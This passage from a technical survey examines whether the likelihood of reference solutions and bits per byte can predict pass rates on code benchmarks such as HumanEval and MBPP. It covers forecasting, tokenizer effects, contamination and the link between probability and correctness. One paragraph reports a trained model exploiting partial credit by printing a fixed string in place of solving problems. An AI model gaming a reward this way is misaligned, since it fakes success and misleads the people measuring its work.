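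Averaging the logarithms of pass rates gives hard problems more influence. Suppose a model has pass rates of 90% and 0.1% on two problems. Raising the lower one to 1% barely changes the ordinary average, from 45.05% to 45.5%, but it raises the average log pass rate from −3.5 to −2.4. A single estimate of zero makes the average log negative infinity, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once within a large sampling budget.

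OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by difficulty. Its forecast of GPT-4's performance was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

Hu and colleagues used a similar curve, with model size N in place of compute:

p = exp(−c / N^α)

Hu and colleagues derived the formula by assuming that the loss on each token of the most probable correct answer falls towards zero as a power of model size, at the same rate for every token. They also assumed that this one answer dominates the model's correct output. The second assumption is doubtful for code because, as they point out, a problem may have many solutions. Even a single text can be split into tokens in several ways. For example, "123" can be one, two or three tokens in GPT-4's token set. The formula is therefore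 better supported by how well it fits the data than by its derivation.

To test it, they trained one series of models on code and another on code and general text. They fitted curves to the six models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the HumanEval pass rate of the seventh, with 2.4 billion.

| | Trained on code | Trained on code and text |
|---|---|---|
| Measured pass rate | 5.990% | 4.279% |
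| Forecast from one curve for the benchmark | 6.550% | 5.191% |
| Forecast from one curve per problem | 5.987% | 4.402% |

The paper's best-known result, an error of 0.05%, is for the code models with a separate curve fitted to each problem. This is a difference of 0.003 percentage points, or less than a hundredth of one HumanEval problem, so luck must have helped. The same method gave an error of 2.9% for the other series. Fitting each problem separately reduced the error in both series, as we would expect if pass rates on easy problems approach 100% while those on hard ones are still near zero.

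### Reference likelihood on the hardest problems

A curve for a single problem needs several pass rates above zero, which the hardest problems don't provide. For these, Hu and colleagues used the loss on the reference solution, which is its negative log-likelihood:

1. On problems with measurable pass rates, they fitted a relation between the loss and the pass rate.
2. For each hard problem, they used the smaller models' losses to predict the loss of the 2.4-billion-parameter model.
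3. They converted the predicted loss into a pass rate with the relation from the first step.

This is rare evidence about how likelihood relates to pass rate on single problems. Hu and colleagues found a relation across many problems but stress that a given loss does not correspond to a particular pass rate. They don't report a correlation coefficient, so it is hard to tell how much the problems scatter around the fitted line.

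The fitted relation is also unclear. For HumanEval, the paper gives it as PU ~ 0.22L for the code models and PU ~ 0.23L for the others, where PU is the estimated pass rate and L is the loss. Taken literally, this would mean that a higher loss goes with a higher pass rate. The intended relation may be that −log p is about 0.22 times the total loss on the solution, which would make p about P(r | x)^0.22. A reference with a probability of 10^(−20) would then go with a pass rate of about 4 in 100,000. If the reference became 1,000 times as likely, the pass rate would rise only 4.6-fold, and the rest of the increase in likelihood would come from the reference share. On this reading, likelihood tracks the pass rate on average but greatly exaggerates changes in it.

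The accurate forecasts are only weak evidence that the conversion works, because hard problems hardly affect the average. Predicting 1% instead of 0.1% for one problem changes the HumanEval score by about 0.005 percentage points. The relation also comes from easier problems and may not hold for harder ones. Checking it would require sampling the hard problems until some programs passed, then comparing the measured pass rates with the converted ones. Hu and colleagues treat the loss as an aid for when compute is limited, and say they would not need it if they could sample every problem until a program passed.

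### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scoring

Some abilities appear to be absent in models below a certain size, then improve quickly above it. Researchers call these abilities emergent. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the choice of score. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that nonlinear or discontinuous scores make abilities seem to emerge, while linear or continuous scores change smoothly.

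Suppose a task requires 60 correct tokens in a row, and a model gets each one right with probability q. As q rises from 0.80 to 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.00015% to 0.18%, 4.6% and 30%. With one attempt per problem, models with q of 0.80 and 0.90 would both score about zero, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly.

The jump in this example happens because success depends steeply on q and because one attempt is too coarse a measurement to detect a small chance of success. Hu and colleagues agree that coarse measurement is a problem, but object that changing the score doesn't explain why the success rate people care about rises so fast. Drawing more samples fixes the coarseness without changing what is measured. The argument about all-or-nothing scoring therefore supports sampling more as much as it supports using likelihood.

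Some jumps remain even with continuous scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) scored models on two sets of multiple-choice questions by the probability of the correct option and by the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Both scores, like ordinary accuracy, improved only once the training loss fell below a threshold. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accepted that some jumps could be real.

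Careful sampling can also reveal that success rates grow faster than expected. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which models had to continue unusual patterns, such as dates in a strange format. On five of them, the success rate grew faster with model size than their formula allows, so a forecast from small models would have been too low.

### Direct and two-step forecasts

Forecasters can fit a curve from compute straight to the pass rate, or take the two-step route through likelihood that Heineman and colleagues used. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, compared the two at Apple. Their direct formula is

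−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is the benchmark score. They fitted it to training runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. On HumanEval, the average error in pass@1 was 1.7 percentage points, or 5.1% of the score. On LBPP, a set of harder Python problems, it was 1.5 points, or 13.4%. A more flexible curve did worse on HumanEval (2.9 points) but better on LBPP (0.7 points).

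They also extended the formula to several attempts:

log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C log k

Here k is the number of attempts, and α, β and δ are fitted constants. When fitted to HumanEval results with k up to 32, the formula predicted the held-out results with an average error of 2.8 points.

In Krajewski and colleagues' comparison, the direct formula had an average relative error of 2.0%, while two versions of the two-step route had errors of 6.4% and 6.7%. They attribute the difference to the second step, which magnifies errors in the predicted likelihood. But the comparison seems to contain no code. Their averages for the direct formula match, to within rounding, those for just five of their twelve benchmarks, all multiple-choice: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. The result may carry over to code, but their figures don't show that it does.

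The closest comparison for generated answers uses maths problems. Schaeffer and colleagues predicted pass@k on 128 problems from each of two benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, using Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They fitted separate curves to training compute, to parameters and training tokens, and to the average probability of the reference solutions. All three curves predicted the largest model's pass@k about equally well. The curve based on reference solutions did slightly better for small k and slightly worse for large k.

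On GSM8K, that curve was by far the most stable. Its constants hardly changed when the researchers fitted it only to models with about 100,000 times less compute than the largest, while the other two curves needed models within a factor of roughly 100 of the largest model's compute. On MATH, this advantage mostly disappeared. The curve also takes the large model's likelihood as its input, which is known only after training. An earlier forecast has to predict the likelihood too, which adds another source of error.

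Both routes can fail when all the small models score near zero. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10^23 operations, which turned out to be 25.9%. A direct fit to models with at most a thousandth of that compute was 13 points too low. The two-step route, using bits per byte on the reference solutions, predicted almost no progress and missed by 16 to 24 points. Bits per byte improved with model size, but the small models' near-zero scores gave no basis for estimating how that improvement translates into correct answers.

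Adding stronger models from other developers fixed the conversion step. The forecasts were still poor, because small errors in the predicted bits per byte caused large errors in the predicted score.

van Adrichem and colleagues got within 3 points by making the problems easier. They mixed the small model's next-token scores with those of a stronger model that had seen the solution, measured accuracy at different amounts of help, and extrapolated to no help at all. Like likelihood, this method needs reference solutions, but it measures whether the answers are correct.

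### Ranking models that almost never succeed

van Adrichem and colleagues also tested whether the likelihood of reference solutions can rank weak models. They chose seven models with success rates between 0.06% and 0.81% on problems from AIME, a high-school maths competition, and established the true order with 4,096 attempts per problem. The likelihood ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.33 with the true order, which corresponds to 14 of the 21 pairs in the right order and 7 in the wrong one. Ranking by success rate needed only about two attempts per problem to do as well.

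On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many fields, the likelihood ranking of another seven models had a correlation of −0.05 with their ranking by success rate, slightly worse than chance. The models' success rates were between 1.7% and 3.0%.

This result does not support assuming that likelihood always beats sampling near zero, but the test was hard for likelihood because the true success rates were very close together and the models came from different families. The reference solutions were also explanations written by much stronger AI models and then edited to remove the final answer, so their style may have mattered a great deal. Nobody seems to have run the same test on code.

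### The fraction of tests passed

Programs also allow a graded score for a single attempt, which is the fraction of tests passed:

fraction passed = (number of tests passed) / (number of tests)

Developers mostly use this score as a reward in reinforcement learning. *MAS-OPD* (2026), for example, uses it to reward a group of models that write and test code together. A program that passes six of eight tests scores 0.75, so the model gets some feedback even when it never solves the problem.

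However, a wrong program can pass most tests. If five of eight tests for a prime-number function use numbers that aren't prime, a program that always answers "not prime" scores 0.63. The average score can also rank models incorrectly. Suppose model A writes a correct program half the time and otherwise fails every test, while model B never writes a correct program but always passes 90% of the tests. Model B has the higher average, 0.9 against 0.5.

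The score is also uneven, because some tests are much easier than others. *Beyond Binary* (2026) finds that partial success in several programming datasets comes disproportionately from tests that models pass easily. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) tries to correct for this by giving more weight to tests that three existing models often failed. This lowers the reward for trivial programs, but a program that fails one important test can still score well.

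Models can learn to exploit partial credit. *Agnostics* (2025) gave a 4-billion-parameter model a reward of 0.2 for any program that ran without an error but printed the wrong answer. The model began to write programs that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0", and it solved fewer problems than a model trained without partial credit. Partial credit for passing some of the tests would allow the same shortcut when a fixed answer passes a few of them.

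### What sampling and scoring cost on one problem

The number of programs a researcher needs to sample depends on whether the aim is to find one correct program or to compare two models. At a pass rate of 1 in 10,000, finding one correct program takes 10,000 samples on average. If a second model's pass rate is twice as high, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 230,000 programs from each model, enough to expect about 23 passes from the weaker one.

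The times per model in the table are estimates based on the speed Schaeffer and colleagues report for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, which took about 36 seconds to write 128 GSM8K solutions on one Nvidia A100 processor. The estimates exclude the time needed to run the tests.

| Pass rate of the weaker model | Programs per pass | Programs per model to detect a doubling | Processor time per model |
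|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 2,300 | 11 minutes |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 23,000 | 1.8 hours |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 230,000 | 18 hours |
| 0.0001% | 1 million | 23 million | 75 days |

Sampling a whole benchmark this way is expensive but sometimes affordable. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that their GSM8K samples cost more than $112,000, but their calculation uses 320,000 samples per problem, while the text of their paper gives 32,000. At 32,000 samples per problem, the cost is about $11,000 for 72 model checkpoints.

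Scoring one reference solution usually takes a fraction of a second, whatever the pass rate is. If the probability of a 60-token reference doubles, its perplexity falls by about 1%, which is easy to detect. However, this may happen because the reference makes up a larger share of the model's correct solutions, not because the pass rate has risen.

Scoring the reference first therefore makes sense. If its probability is 1 in 500, the model needs at most 500 attempts per pass on average at temperature 1. If the probability is 10^(−20), the pass rate could still be high, and a few hundred samples would show this.

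## Comparing models from different families

Models from different developers differ in their training data, tokenizers and answer formats. Any of these differences can change the likelihood of a reference solution without a corresponding change in pass rate, so likelihood is harder to use in place of pass rate here than when comparing two prompts or two checkpoints of one model.

The two main studies of this question for code measure how well each model predicts code recently posted on GitHub, rather than reference solutions. A GitHub file is not an answer to a benchmark problem, so the identity P(r | x) = p × s no longer applies. The score measures general familiarity with code and cannot show which problems are hard for a model. The advantages of GitHub files are that they come from many authors, so no single author's style dominates, and that researchers can choose files newer than the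 models' training data.

Both studies use bits per character (BPC), which divides by the number of characters instead of bytes. For code written only in ASCII characters, BPC equals BPB.

### A nearly straight line in 2024

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 98 million characters of mostly Python code that appeared on GitHub between June and September 2023. The title refers to compression because a model that assigns a text a higher likelihood can encode it in fewer bits. The researchers measured bits per character (BPC) on the GitHub code for 28 models with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters and compared it with pass@1 on HumanEval, MBPP and DS-1000, a set of data science problems. Each model wrote one program per problem by greedy decoding.

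The correlation between BPC and benchmark score was −0.903 for HumanEval, −0.916 for MBPP and −0.946 for DS-1000. A correlation of −1 would mean that scores rise in a perfect straight line as BPC falls. DS-1000 may have come closest because popular new Python projects are mostly about data science and machine learning. The correlation was much weaker when Huang and colleagues deliberately mismatched the text and the benchmarks, for example by comparing BPC on GitHub code with scores on general knowledge.

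These correlations are high partly because the models differ so much in ability. Their HumanEval scores ranged from 9.8% to 54.9%, and almost any sensible measure would distinguish the weakest models from the strongest. The table shows some of the published results in order of BPC.

| Model | BPC | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 0.225 | 54.9% | 60.4% |
| Jamba 52B | 0.244 | 31.7% | 48.4% |
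| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.262 | 48.2% | 60.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.310 | 29.9% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 0.316 | 32.9% | 46.2% |
| Falcon 40B | 0.320 | 25.0% | 23.2% |
| Falcon 7B | 0.393 | 9.8% | 12.4% |

The 28 models form 378 pairs. The model with the lower BPC has the higher HumanEval score in 328 of them (87%) and the higher MBPP score in 333 (88%). But among the 12 models with the lowest BPC, the lower-BPC model has the higher score in only 40 of 66 pairs (61%) on each benchmark, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. BPC therefore separated the strong models from the weak ones here but was a poor guide to which of two strong models was better.

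The three DeepSeek-Coder models consistently scored higher than their BPC predicted. Huang and colleagues suspected that the developers had trained them on private data resembling HumanEval and MBPP, but had no reliable way to check.

The study took two precautions that matter for anyone repeating it. It limited every model to 1,900 tokens of context, because a longer context helps a model predict a large file but doesn't help on a short benchmark problem. It also compared only base models, because instruction tuning changes how a model predicts ordinary text.

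The correlation also depends on the amount of text. In a test with web text and general knowledge questions, it strengthened as the sample grew from 50,000 characters and levelled off at about 3 million. If HumanEval's 164 reference solutions average 300 characters, they total about 49,000 characters. Less text may be enough because these solutions are much closer to the task than random GitHub files, but a few unusual solutions can still noticeably affect the average.

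### Newer models and a curve instead of a line

A year later, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with newer code models in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* and found no clear relation between BPC and average scores. They attribute this more to the scores than to the likelihoods. Some developers mix instruction data into the first stage of training, which raises benchmark scores, and the scores that developers report for their own models are inconsistent. Other models can solve a problem but answer in a form that the test software cannot use.

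To remove these differences, Xuyang and colleagues briefly trained every model further on output format, a step they call format annealing. The training used 4,995 examples of code repair, functions with descriptions, and solved LeetCode problems, all rewritten to match the benchmarks' prompts. They then ran the models on a wider set of tests covering code generation, repair, explanation and reasoning. They also collected 17.2 million characters of new text from GitHub projects created between May and November 2024.

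After these changes, BPC had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the combined score. The fitted relation has the form

log C = a − b × BPC

where C is the combined score and a and b are positive or negative constants chosen to fit the data, with b above zero. Each equal drop in BPC then multiplies the score by the same factor. Suppose a drop of 0.05 raises the score from 20% to 30%. Further drops of the same size would raise it to 45%, then 67.5%, then 101%, which is impossible. The curve can therefore describe only a limited range of models, and must bend as scores approach 100%. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the straight line of 2024 was a section of this curve that looked straight.

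C includes tasks such as explaining code and predicting a program's output, so the −0.956 is not a correlation with pass rates on code generation alone. Fits for single tasks were worse. Code generation fitted reasonably well and code repair poorly, probably because the repair benchmark has only a few, hard problems. McEval, a multilingual benchmark, showed almost no relation. Qwen models often followed their answers with long stretches of repetition or meaningless characters, which pushed some of their scores below 10%. Xuyang and colleagues conclude that BPC is not yet accurate enough to calculate a model's score on any particular benchmark.

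It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the format training, because the benchmarks, the text and the score scale changed at the same time. The best evidence that the training helped is that individual models moved towards the curve. CodeLlama's 7- and 13-billion-parameter models had scored too low for their BPC and moved up, while some models that had scored too high moved down. But training on solved LeetCode problems may teach a model more than format. The researchers tried to limit this by using data the models had probably seen before and stopping the training early.

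### Empty answers

The test software must extract the program from a model's response before running it. If the model formats its code in an unexpected way, or writes only a placeholder such as `pass` (a Python statement that does nothing), there may be no usable program to run. Xuyang and colleagues counted how often this resulted in an empty answer on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests.

| Model | Empty answers before format training | After |
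|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 136 | 1 |
| CodeGemma-2B | 55 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 13 | 4 |
| Granite-8B-Code | 12 | 3 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 10 | 2 |

MBPP+ has just under 400 problems, so if the counts are for one answer per problem, StarCoder2-3B failed about a third of them before any test ran.

BPC on GitHub code cannot detect this failure, because the model never has to answer a question. The likelihood of a reference solution can detect it in principle, but dividing by length makes the effect tiny, as with the model that usually writes gibberish. Suppose a model starts its answer with a placeholder 90% of the time, and otherwise writes the reference with near certainty. The placeholder habit lowers the reference's log-likelihood by log2(10), or about 3.3 bits. Over a 300-byte solution, that is 0.011 bits per byte, about the difference between two neighbouring models in the 2024 study.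 Yet the pass rate at temperature 1 is only about 10%. At temperature 0.2, which Xuyang and colleagues used, the model would write the placeholder more than 99.99% of the time, so the pass rate would be almost zero.

Whether formatting failures should count depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A programmer who wants to use the model without further training needs working answers, and the pass rate correctly penalises a model that does not give them. A developer who plans to train the model further may care more about what it could do after an hour of format training, in which case likelihood may be the better guide.

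### What bits per byte does and does not fix

Perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens. For example, if two untrained models give every token the same probability, each has a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary, so a model with 32,000 tokens looks four times as good as one with 128,000.

Bits per byte does not depend on the number of tokens, so many researchers call it independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, showed that it isn't, using the same test of untrained models:

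BPB = (tokens per byte) × log2(vocabulary size)

A larger vocabulary lowers the number of tokens per byte, because longer tokens cover the text in fewer pieces, but raises the number of bits per token. These effects do not cancel out. On a collection of code in twelve languages, an untrained model with 8,271 tokens scored 4.25 bits per byte, the lowest of any vocabulary size tested. With about a million tokens, it scored 5.37. The larger vocabulary raised the bits per token from 13 to 20, but lengthened the average token only from about 3.1 bytes to 3.7.

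The difference between the two untrained models' scores is real in one sense, because the models do predict different texts. Developers build a vocabulary from existing text and give common strings their own tokens, so even choosing tokens at random produces some common strings. Schaeffer and Koyejo proved that no measure can have all three of these desirable properties: the true distribution of text always scores best, models with the same predictions get the same score, and untrained models tie. Bits per byte (BPB) has the first two. Subtracting each model's untrained score would make untrained models tie, but then two models with identical predictions could get different scores.

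Training removes much of this head start, so the more important test uses trained models. Clara Meister had trained the same 24-layer network with 85 different tokenizers, on the same documents in the same order. Schaeffer and Koyejo measured BPB on the text of each benchmark and compared it with pass@1 for about 75 of the tokenizers. The correlation was −0.22 for MBPP, which is compatible with zero, and −0.28 for HumanEval.

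Noise explains some of this weakness. The models had only about a billion parameters, and their scores varied little more between tokenizers than between two training runs with the same tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo estimate that noise would limit the correlation's magnitude to 0.51 for MBPP and 0.77 for HumanEval. Dividing the observed correlations by these limits suggests that they would be around −0.4 on both benchmarks without noise, still far weaker than the −0.9 in the 2024 study.

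The test scores each problem's description as well as its reference solution, so a tokenizer that suits English descriptions improves the score without affecting the code. Scoring only the solution, given the description, might produce a stronger correlation.

Measuring BPB on new text resembling the training data, rather than on benchmarks, did not help much here. BPB on separate code had a rank correlation of −0.31 with HumanEval and −0.18 with MBPP. BPB on multilingual text had a rank correlation of +0.36 with MBPP, so tokenizers that made this text less probable tended to have higher MBPP scores.

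The 2024 and 2026 results are compatible. Huang and colleagues compared models whose very large differences in size and training outweighed the effects of the tokenizer. Meister's models differed mainly in their tokenizers, so their bits per byte mostly reflected how each one encoded text. A difference of 0.1 bits per byte between two families is probably meaningful, but a difference of 0.01 could easily come from the tokenizer.

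Schaeffer and Koyejo also explain where the extra bits go. They split the cost of a correct answer into three parts, which for code would be

−log2 P(r | x) = −log2 P(usable program) − log2 P(correct, if usable) − log2 P(reference, if correct)

The first two parts together depend only on the pass rate, and the last depends only on the reference share. Nobody can calculate the parts exactly for code, because that would require adding up the probabilities of all correct programs. They can be calculated for multiple-choice questions, where the list of options is short. Across 49 models and 16 comparisons, changing the tokenizer mostly changed the probability that the model would give one of the listed options, and had less effect on which option was most likely.

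The first part affects the pass rate on code, as StarCoder2's empty answers show, but not accuracy on multiple-choice questions, because there the evaluator considers only the listed options. The result therefore explains why BPB and multiple-choice accuracy disagree, but it may overstate how much BPB and pass rates will disagree on code.

### Memorised reference solutions

HumanEval and MBPP have been public since 2021, and copies of their solutions have spread across the web. If a model's training data included a reference solution, which researchers call contamination, the model will usually assign that solution a higher likelihood, even if it is no better at writing other programs.

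Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two large public training collections for the solutions. They first compared each solution with every stretch of code of the same length by counting the characters that differed. For the 500 closest matches, they then used a plagiarism detector to compare program structure, ignoring variable names and spacing. The table gives the share of solutions with a perfect match by either method.

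| Collection | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile (general text with some code) | 12.2% | 3.6% |
| The Stack (code) | 18.9% | 20.8% |

The Stack's creators had already tried to remove both benchmarks by searching for exact strings. The later search may have missed copies, since it covered only the most relevant part of each collection and looked for one solution per problem. Some of its perfect matches were also false. The detector gave a score of 100 to a program that counts numbers at or below zero, although the MBPP solution counts those at or above zero.

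Contamination inflates pass rates as well as likelihoods. StarCoderBase, a model with 15.5 billion parameters trained on The Stack, solved 71.2% of the 104 MBPP problems with a match in that dataset and 33.8% of the rest. The matched problems do not seem to have been easier, since CodeGen-NL, trained on The Pile, solved only 11.5% of them and about 22% of the others. On HumanEval, StarCoderBase solved 64.5% of the matched problems and 22.6% of the rest, but most of the solutions found in The Pile were also in The Stack, so those problems may simply be easy.

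Removing test problems that have similar code in the training data narrowed the gap between models. StarCoderBase led Pythia-12B by 23.8 percentage points on all of MBPP, but by only 13.9 points after Riddell and colleagues removed the problems with a similarity score above 80. The ranking of the three models they tested stayed the same.

Likelihood is more sensitive to contamination than the pass rate. Suppose a model has partly memorised a 60-token solution, which lowers its perplexity from 1.5 to 1.2. The probability of the solution rises from about 3 in 100 billion to 2 in 100,000, but this guarantees a pass rate of only 0.002%. If the model memorises the solution well enough to give it a probability of 0.5, the pass rate must be at least 50%, so both measures are inflated. Memorising one of HumanEval's 18 defective reference solutions could even improve the likelihood while making the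 model more likely to fail the stricter tests.

*Keep Evaluation Fair* (2026) describes two problems that DeepSeek-Coder failed, one from MBXP-Python, which is based on MBPP, and one from EvoCodeBench. The researchers then trained the model on a quarter of the two benchmarks, including both problems. Its new answers to both were closer to the reference solutions, but it solved only the MBXP-Python problem.

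Training on a benchmark can raise a model's score on it without improving its score on another. In a controlled experiment, *Generalization or Memorization* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) trained CodeLlama on HumanEval mixed with 50,000 other pieces of code that excluded MBPP. The model's HumanEval score kept rising, while its MBPP score stagnated or fell. Its answers also became less varied. Two answers to the same problem were identical about 0.35% of the time before the training, and more than 20 times as often after the model had seen HumanEval once.

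In a test by Dong and colleagues, unusually low perplexity did not reveal which solutions code models had memorised. They had deliberately contaminated the models to different degrees, and perplexity on the original solution scored 0.491 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. Training may still have changed the perplexities, but short, conventional solutions have low perplexity anyway, and some of the contaminated models had been trained on a different correct solution from the one scored. Checking whether a model's sampled answers were nearly identical to its greedy answer worked better, scoring 0.761.

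Estimates of contamination also depend heavily on the method. *MHPP* (2024) reports that a leakage detection tool flagged 65.4% of MBPP's test problems, over three times the share that Riddell and colleagues found in The Stack. MBPP's crowdworkers could consult the web, so some solutions may have been online before the benchmark existed. Suspected leakage does not always raise scores. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) used slight changes to prompts to measure how much eight code models seemed to benefit from memorisation. It found surprisingly little benefit on two benchmarks of real software bugs that many researchers had assumed were leaked.

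Computing likelihoods on new GitHub code avoids most contamination of the likelihoods, but not of the pass rates. A contaminated model should therefore have a higher pass rate than its BPC predicts, as the DeepSeek-Coder models did. Such a gap only hints at contamination, since training on many short programming exercises might also raise a model's pass rate. Computing likelihoods on the reference solutions would hide the gap, because contamination would improve both measures.

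### Differences between programming languages

The programming language of the scored code also affects the comparison. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues, 2025) measured perplexity on 2,254 files from 881 GitHub projects, with 161 in each of 14 languages. Java, C#, Go and PHP had the lowest perplexity under Llama 3.2 3B, an open model from Meta, and Shell, C, R and Perl had the highest. Comments raised perplexity but hardly changed the order of the languages.

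Kotti and colleagues found no significant relation between perplexity and each language's share of the projects in their estimate of Llama's training data. Models may still predict some languages better because they have seen more of them, since 14 languages are too few to rule out a relation. Newer languages tended to have lower perplexity.

They then scored the same files with 11 other models. The models largely agreed on which languages were predictable, with a typical correlation of about 0.95 between two models' results. Perplexity was low for Java and high for Shell in every model. The exact perplexities varied between models, as did the order of languages with similar scores. Some of that variation must come from differences between tokenizers, because the study used perplexity per token.

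Kotti and colleagues did not generate programs or run tests, so their results don't show that models write better Java than Shell. A language can also have low perplexity because it requires a lot of repetitive text. Dividing by bytes would not solve this, since the repetitive text also adds bytes.

The main risk in comparing models is a mismatch between the scored text and the benchmark. A model trained mostly on Java could get a good average BPC on a collection with a lot of Java and still do badly on HumanEval, which is entirely in Python. Comments add a similar risk, because a model that is good at English can predict them well without being good at code. Xuyang and colleagues fitted their curve separately for two languages, using only text and benchmarks in that language, and it fitted well for Python but not for SQL. They attribute the poor fit to training data that is mostly Python,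 which leaves the models with uneven skills in SQL.

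## Do models give higher probability to their own correct programs?

When a model writes a program, it computes the probability of each token. If models gave higher probability to their correct programs than to their wrong ones, a developer could use these probabilities to decide which programs to trust, without tests or a reference solution.

This question is separate from whether the likelihood of a reference solution tracks the pass rate, because a model's own program may be wrong. If a model gives a wrong program a probability of 0.6, its pass rate at temperature 1 is at most 40%.

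### A study of eight ways to generate answers

*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) compares the log-probability of models' answers with whether the answers were correct. The 14 models were base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 (0.6 to 8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and Olmo 3. HumanEval was the only coding benchmark. The other five were MATH500 (maths), GPQA (science), MMLU (general knowledge), MedQA (medicine) and IFEval (following instructions such as formatting rules). The models could write at most 3,072 tokens, and the main experiments turned off Qwen3's separate reasoning mode.

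Four of the eight generation methods change how the model picks each token. One lowers the temperature, and the other three exclude unlikely tokens by different rules. The remaining four favor answers that are probable as a whole. Beam search extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable. Best-of-N samples N complete answers and returns the most probable one. The last two methods approximate power sampling, which draws an answer y to a prompt x with probability proportional to P(y | x)^α. If α is 4 and one answer is twice as probable as another, power sampling draws it 16 times as often.

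### Four ways to compare probability with correctness

Zenn and Geiping measured the correlation at four levels. They show the results for single benchmarks in charts. For HumanEval, the direction of the correlation is clearer from the charts than its exact size.

Comparing a model's programs for different problems can show whether the more probable ones pass more often. For example, a model might give its program for adding 1 to every list element a log-probability of −3 and its program for a harder problem −40. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the correlation between probability and correctness was nearly perfect on MATH500 and positive but smaller on HumanEval. Across the benchmarks, the correlations were mostly positive for post-trained models. They varied more for base models and were consistently negative on IFEval. The generation method made little difference.

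Another way to test this is to have a model write 32 programs for the same problem and check whether the passing ones are more probable than the failing ones. On HumanEval, the correlations between probability and passing for single problems were spread evenly around zero, for both base and post-trained Qwen3 models. Only MATH500 had a clearly positive average. Correlations tended to be higher on problems that the model solved more often, but with a lot of overlap.

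Changing the settings of a single method to produce more probable answers, such as raising N from 8 to 32 in best-of-N, reduced accuracy about as often as it improved it. Neither base nor post-trained models showed a consistent pattern across benchmarks or on HumanEval specifically.

A method such as power sampling might produce more probable programs than low-temperature sampling without more of them passing. Zenn and Geiping compared each method at its best setting with low-temperature sampling, and none was reliably more accurate across benchmarks. The link between probability and accuracy was weaker on HumanEval than on MATH500, with more cases in which the two moved in opposite directions. This again applied to both base and post-trained models.

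### How easy problems can produce the whole correlation

The probability a model gives its programs can correlate positively with their correctness across problems, even if the correlation within each problem is zero or negative. For example, if a model writes ten programs for an easy problem and ten for a hard one, the correlation can be positive across all twenty but zero or negative within each set of ten.

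| | Passing programs | Log-probability of each | Failing programs | Log-probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 9 | −6 | 1 | −4 |
| Hard problem | 1 | −42 | 9 | −40 |

Across all 20 programs, log-probability correlates with passing at 0.78. But within each of the two problems, every failing program is more probable than every passing one, so picking the most probable program would give a wrong one both times. The correlation arises only because the model's programs for the easy problem are more probable and more often correct.

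Researchers often report this kind of result as an AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score that carries no information gets 0.5. In the example, log-probability has an AUROC of 0.81 over all the programs and 0 on each problem. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the overall figure into two parts:

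overall AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems)

Here λ is the fraction of correct–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same problem. In the example, λ is 0.18 and the AUROC is 0 within problems and 0.99 between them, so the overall AUROC is 0.18 × 0 + 0.82 × 0.99 = 0.81.

If a study uses one answer per problem, λ (the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which both programs answer the same problem) is zero, so its AUROC cannot show whether a score picks out the better of two answers to one problem. Sampling more answers hardly changes this unless the researcher analyses each problem separately. With the same number of programs for each of HumanEval's 164 problems, λ is at most 1/164.

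A problem's difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. Bulut reached 0.873 on 192,000 answers that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave to maths problems, using an estimate of each problem's difficulty made without the text of the answer being judged.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested five models on maths and science questions, using four measures of how certain a model was of its next token. For every model and measure, certainty was better at predicting which questions the model would usually get right than which of its answers to one question were right. Part of the gap may arise because the scores for whole questions average over many answers, which reduces noise.

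The same problem affects reference solutions. Easy problems tend to have short, conventional references, so models may give those references high probability and also solve the problems often. Reference-solution perplexity could therefore correlate strongly with pass rate across HumanEval even if it were useless for comparing two prompts on one problem. The CodeLlama study of prompt examples had this weakness.

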